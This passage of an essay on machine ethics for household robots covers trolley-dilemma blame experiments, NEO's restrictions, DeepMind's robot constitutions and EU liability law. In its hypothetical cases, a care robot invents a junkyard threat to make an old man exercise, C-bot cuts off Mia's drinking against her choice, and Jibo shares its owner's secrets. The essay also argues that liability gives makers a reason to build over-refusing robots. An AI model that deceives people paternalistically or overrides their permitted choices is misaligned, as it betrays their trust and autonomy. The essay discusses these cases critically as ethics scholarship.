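Long-term use has a similar problem as a measure of acceptance. If Emma's robot brings whisky whenever she asks, she may use it ten times a day and wish each morning that it had refused. Heavy use shows that people haven't rejected a robot, but a robot that feeds an addiction could score very well on this measure.

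A fairer test would give the same household two versions of one robot, perhaps for three months each. One version might accept Mr Smith's first refusal to exercise, while the other tried twice more. The company would explain the difference and let him pay to keep whichever he preferred. The test would work well for reminders, but not for the junkyard lie. If the company warned Mr Smith that one version might invent threats, he would probably stop believing them. If it didn't warn him, he might choose that version because he felt healthier, without knowing that it might lie to him.

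## What builders choose and what they are held responsible for

A company that let Mr Smith choose between two versions of Jonas would still have to design both and take responsibility for them. People who dislike what a robot does can blame the robot, its owner or the engineers who made it.

### When the story mentions the engineers

Chen and Xie used four versions of the mine story, and each participant read only one. One version has a repairman at the switch, and another has a repair robot. A third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. In the last, the robot is still at the switch, but participants judge the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

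| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The differences are clearest in the last column. Support for diverting the train was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot and 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot whose story doesn't mention its programmers. If people judged these versions alike, gaps that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

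The comparison with the repairman is much less certain. Support was 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot and 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, but neither difference was statistically significant. On permissibility, the programmed robot did significantly worse than both the repairman and the other robot, while the results for the engineers were borderline. With only about 250 people in each group, the small differences between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. People seem stricter about a robot when reminded that somebody programmed it, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that they are stricter about engineers than about the repairman.

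Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object more to an engineer turning a tragic exception into a rule for every future case than to the single act, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two, and an AI model sorted the explanations. It classed 17.3% as deontological for the robot and 26.7% for the engineers. Objections to robots making life-and-death decisions were most common for the programmed robot (12.4%, against 5.6% for the engineers), so dislike of the rule may explain the engineers' result better. Chen and Xie treat this part of the analysis as tentative.

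Every robot on sale has been programmed, and if one hurts somebody, the news will name the company. The last two rows are therefore a better guide to a manufacturer's reputation than the second. They give the manufacturer a reason to prefer a robot that follows a rule against sacrificing anyone, rather than one that counts lives, although Chen and Xie don't draw that conclusion. They argue that people make a moral choice when they decide whether a machine should meet the standards they apply to humans, to machines or to the people who design machines.

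The reason is weak, because almost two thirds of participants still thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train. A manufacturer who followed the majority would install the utilitarian choice. A more cautious manufacturer might worry about the rest, since her customers and any future jury will include some of them. But engineers would also have to program a rule against diverting the train, and that rule would leave four miners to die. Chen and Xie didn't ask how much people would blame the engineers for those deaths.

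They also tested only one dilemma, in which the death is a side effect, and collected only yes-or-no answers from Americans. Participants weren't told whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on examples, which people might consider less deliberate. Nobody has run the four versions with Jonas and the junkyard. People might forgive a tired nurse for telling Mr Smith that lie but still be appalled that a company had made it policy.

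### What the makers of robots restrict

Households in the United States can already order 1X's robot NEO. The company's product page, *NEO*, describes a built-in language model that handles conversation and a second model, Redwood AI, that learns and repeats chores. When NEO doesn't know how to do a complex task, a 1X employee, called an Expert, can supervise it remotely. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that 1X started factory production in California at the end of April 2026, gave the first robots to its own employees, and expected to deliver to some American customers by the end of the year.

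Most of the published restrictions concern physical safety and privacy. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO will not handle anything hot, heavy or sharp for now, and that homes with young children don't qualify for the early-adopter programme. SMARTmania adds that 1X has initially blocked all cooking. Owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, but they then have to clean those rooms themselves. An Expert can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled and after the owner approves the connection by voice or phone. The lights on NEO's ears change colour while the Expert is in control.

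These restrictions are deontological in form. NEO will not carry hot tea to Mr Smith, however cold he is, and does not weigh the benefit against the risk. But the ban exists because the robot might spill the tea, so 1X could lift the ban once NEO's hands improve, whereas a Kantian duty wouldn't lapse for that reason. The rule about Experts is closer to Kant because it depends on the owner's consent. However, it doesn't require consent from visitors, whom an Expert could also see through the robot's cameras, although the company promises to blur people in the picture.

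People who reserved 1X's NEO robot learned little about how it would handle moral conflicts. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict the robot to personal, domestic use and cap the company's liability under those terms at the deposit. They don't list requests that NEO must refuse, or mention keeping secrets or telling the truth. Customers receive the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase.

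Boston Dynamics sells its four-legged robot Spot for workplaces. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) warn buyers that Spot is not intended for use in the home or near children, and that its safe use depends on following the documentation. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the warranty doesn't cover defects caused by abuse, misuse or use outside the robot's specifications. Both documents put much of the responsibility on the customer, which is more reasonable for a factory with a safety officer than for an elderly man living alone.

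Makers have a commercial reason to deal with injuries before lies, because a robot that hurts its owner will lose customers before anybody asks whether it is honest. The Robot Report, a trade publication, calls safety in the home the primary hurdle to acceptance of these robots, and notes that the heads of Figure and Tesla have announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026.

Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, said in a podcast interview covered by the Spanish site Xataka in *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* that a human operator steps in remotely when the NEO robot's own model fails. The recording of the operator's actions is then valuable for retraining the model. Børnich expects remote control to remain useful even when robots can work alone. When he is travelling, he attends company meetings by controlling a NEO remotely.

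An operator could settle moral conflicts as well as practical ones, but only if he is there. Mr Smith may refuse his insulin at six in the morning, when no Expert is scheduled. An operator hired to help a robot fold laundry also has no special authority over Mr Smith's health. And if the robot is trained on recordings of operators, it could learn their moral habits as well as their practical skills. An operator who used white lies to persuade reluctant customers might teach thousands of robots to do the same, except where owners had used their right to keep their data out of training.

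### Rules in plain English

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind gives a robot's model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language placed before each request.

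In one example, Sermanet and colleagues give the model a list of rules, called a constitution, and a picture of a kitchen. They tell it that it is a robot chef with a customer waiting, and ask whether an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on violates the constitution. The model answers yes, because a lit stove is a fire hazard, cites the rule about hazards, and proposes turning off the stove first. The researchers suggest eventually giving this check to a separate, protected "safety brain" that could block instructions from the robot's main model, though they haven't built one.

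Of the older approaches to programming ethics, Utilibot was supposed to add up scores, and the Kantian theorem prover derives a prohibition from axioms. A language model instead interprets the rule and the scene together, using patterns it learned in training, so it can apply a rule about hazards to a stove the rule doesn't mention. But no line in the program fixes the answer, so an engineer can test the robot on thousands of scenes and still be unable to prove what it will do in the next one.

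Makers can also train the model itself. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind gave one of its robot models extra training on safety questions and then compared its answers with people's judgments. The report describes the results as providing some initial assurance.

Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their constitutions automatically. They began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One AI model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another made the edit. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software combined the rules and removed overlaps and conflicts. The researchers also built test questions from hospital injury reports.

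The best combination of model and constitution agreed with people's judgments on 84.3% of the test, more than models with no constitution or with one written by hand. The score measures verdicts on scenes presented in words and pictures, most of them about physical danger, so it gives little idea of how a robot would treat a patient who refuses his pills.

Two of the published constitutions show how much a robot's rules depend on their source. One has 18 rules drawn from the edited pictures, and none mentions lying. It requires the robot to avoid causing people distress or confusion, which counts against telling Mr Smith about the junkyard, but also to put people's safety and well-being first always, which might favour telling him. Another constitution, drawn from science fiction, forbids manipulation and requires respect for people's explicit choices, so its rules count against the lie much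 more clearly. The difference makes sense because a broken promise, unlike a knife near a child, can't be shown in a picture of a kitchen.

Sermanet and colleagues also have a language model look for cases in which a rule gives a bad result, amend the rule to cover them, and repeat the search. For example, a robot that strictly followed Asimov's ban on injuring people might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law allows for minimising harm. Amending one constitution this way raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

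Each amendment may be sensible, but together they can make a deontological design more utilitarian. A ban on lying could gain an exception for lies that prevent serious harm, and Jonas would then have to estimate the harm to Mr Smith's heart. A manufacturer who wanted a Kantian robot would have to reject such amendments even if they made the robot's decisions match more people's judgments.

Very short constitutions rely on the model already being inclined to behave well, but long, detailed ones work better when somebody has tampered with the model. Even a long constitution won't help if the model doesn't follow it, and in household tests by Han, Kim and Jo, models told to put one value first often failed to do so.

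Sermanet and colleagues expect a factory and a hospital to need different rules, and they don't recommend one constitution for every robot. They offer their own examples for research only and want people to review a constitution before using it. A constitution has a clear advantage over a table of scores because Mr Smith could read it.

### What the law counts as harm

ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. It deals with wrong decisions by robots as well as hazards such as batteries and moving parts. But under the standard, a decision is wrong when it creates a risk of harm, so a lie that gets a man to exercise would not obviously violate it.

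The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines that act with some autonomy to communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way people can understand. Makers must also consider the psychological stress of working with these machines. The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU safety rules cover, so its effect on a home humanoid may depend on how regulators classify the robot.

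The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or data loss. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability in a contract. According to SMARTmania, NEO should reach countries outside the United States from 2027, so robots sold in Europe would be covered.

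Liability for injuries gives a company a reason to build robots that refuse too much. Suppose a glass of whisky gives a man 5 units of pleasure and a 1% chance of a fall that would do him 200 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units, so a utilitarian robot would bring the drink. A Kantian robot would probably bring it too, because the decision is the man's. But the company may have to pay for the fall and gets none of the pleasure, so it has a reason to build a stricter robot than either theory recommends.

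The need to sell robots, however, gives builders a reason to limit refusals. Customers will return a robot that refuses too often, and it will then do no good, as the adoption calculation showed. This pressure is weaker when a hospital or insurer pays for the robot and the patient can't return it.

The law also puts much less pressure on companies to make robots honest. If Mr Smith believes the junkyard story, exercises more and comes to no harm, he has no injury to claim for under the directive. A company that considered only its liability for injuries would therefore worry more about the whisky than the lie, though other laws might protect him from deception.

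### The designer, the user and the lawmaker

The philosopher Jason Millar had this motive in mind when he imagined C-bot, a care robot like the one in the poll about Emma's whisky. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic with a broken pelvis and arm, rents C-bot so she can leave hospital early. Within a week, it decides that she has drunk too much and cuts her off. Millar supposes that its makers added the limit to reduce their liability, which he considers reasonable for them, but for Mia it means that the robot has taken over a choice that was hers to make in her own home.

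Millar starts from hard moral cases, which have no objective answer. When a robot settles such a case without asking the person it most affects, it acts as a moral proxy, like a relative who makes decisions for a patient. Doctors used to make such decisions for their patients, but medicine has since rejected the practice as paternalism. Millar sees little reason to let engineers make such decisions for users. In his view, the robot's code and settings are paternalistic even if nobody at the company has ever heard of Mia.

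He doesn't think a robot must ask about everything. A patient who has agreed to a course of treatment lets the nurse choose many of the drugs without asking again, but the nurse must ask if the treatment changes. C-bot could likewise choose when to bring Mia her lunch. Before renting the robot to Mia, the company could have asked her what it should do about alcohol, or at least told her about the limit, which she learned of only when the robot refused her.

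Asking in advance won't settle every case. Mia might accept a limit in hospital and later demand a drink at home, and the robot would have to treat one of these as her real decision. Her addiction may also put her ability to choose in doubt, as Emma's did. Millar allows for this by forbidding only "morally problematic" paternalism, so designers still have to decide which paternalism is problematic.

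Users' authority is also limited when other people are involved. In another of Millar's cases, Steve buys a small talking robot, Jibo, to help him impress women he brings home. While he is cooking, Jibo tells his date very personal stories about him because it predicts that they will improve his chances. Steve should have had a say in whether Jibo shared them. But Jibo also uses social networks and other data to study the woman, and Steve can't agree to that for her. Millar recognises that designers should consider everyone whose moral situation a robot changes, as well as its owner.

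Some evidence suggests that the public doesn't want engineers to decide. The Open Roboethics Initiative asked people about a driverless car that must kill either its passenger or a child who has fallen in the road. Millar reports that 77% denied that engineers had the moral authority to choose, and that respondents were roughly split over whether the driver or lawmakers should. He warns against treating such polls as decisive.

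Millar wants the amount of scrutiny to match the possible harm. Ethicists would handle the hardest cases and train engineers to deal with common ones using a written evaluation form. He disagrees with Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who want ethicists inside the design team and doubt that a little training can replace them. Millar accepts that engineers will miss some problems, but points out that hospitals already work this way because they don't have enough ethicists for every case.

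### Whether a robot should reason about morality

In a 2019 article, van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argued that nobody had given a good reason for building artificial moral agents, machines that make moral judgments without a person's input at the time. Formosa and Ryan reply to them point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

Much of the dispute is about whether safe machines are enough. A lift door can hurt people, but it needs only a sensor to be safe, not moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that engineers can limit where a complicated machine operates. Robbins later gave the example of a dishwasher, which avoids most of the problems of a humanoid washing dishes because everything happens inside a box. Jonas could be limited in a similar way. If it could only play recorded reminders and report whether Mr Smith had pressed a button, it could not invent a story about a junkyard,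 but it would also be much less useful to him.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They think some other robots need moral judgment when handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A robot that is merely safe won't push anyone into a river, but it won't rescue anyone either. Safety also can't determine which of two people a robot should protect when it can't protect both. And a robot designed only for safety might make sure a patient always takes his medicine, overriding his right to refuse it.

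The last case is the most common one in a home, but it supports moral machines less than it seems to. A manufacturer can anticipate refusals and install a simple rule, such as never using force and calling the nurse only about insulin. The robot then respects the patient without making a moral judgment of its own. Unlike car crashes, most household conflicts also develop slowly enough for the robot to call someone.

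A simple rule does badly when something unexpected happens. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner, but whose car won't start if the driver has been drinking. They use the example to argue that people don't know precisely which uses of a machine are immoral, so engineers shouldn't try to build that knowledge in. Formosa and Ryan reply that the car with the simple rule still won't start, and ask why that is better than a car that could take her danger into account.

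Formosa and Ryan's answer is persuasive for that woman, but flexibility has drawbacks for everybody else. They acknowledge that a machine with moral judgment can be harder to predict, and that a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for moral reasons, which would make it less trustworthy.

Robots with written constitutions have made this dispute less clear-cut. Formosa and Ryan count a machine as a limited kind of moral agent if it represents moral rules explicitly, applies them to new situations and acts on the result, even if it isn't conscious. A robot that reads "respect the privacy and property of others" and declines to open a letter arguably qualifies. A company that uses a language model to apply such rules has already given its robot some moral judgment, and has to decide how much to give it and when the robot must stop and ask.

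Critics also worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine makes a choice that none of its makers fully controlled and for which no one is fully to blame. Formosa and Ryan draw a comparison with dog owners, who can be responsible for a bite even if they did not control the dog at that moment. They think laws can fill the gap, for instance by making manufacturers liable or requiring owners to buy insurance. Such laws would compensate the victim, though people may still want to see a particular person punished.

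Several parties could have contributed to a lie by Jonas. One company may have trained the language model and another written the constitution. An operator may have set a bad example, and Mr Smith's daughter chose a setting that put his health first. If the constitution banned lying outright and Jonas lied anyway, investigators would look for a fault in the model or its training. If an amendment allowed lies that prevent serious harm, they could ask who approved it.
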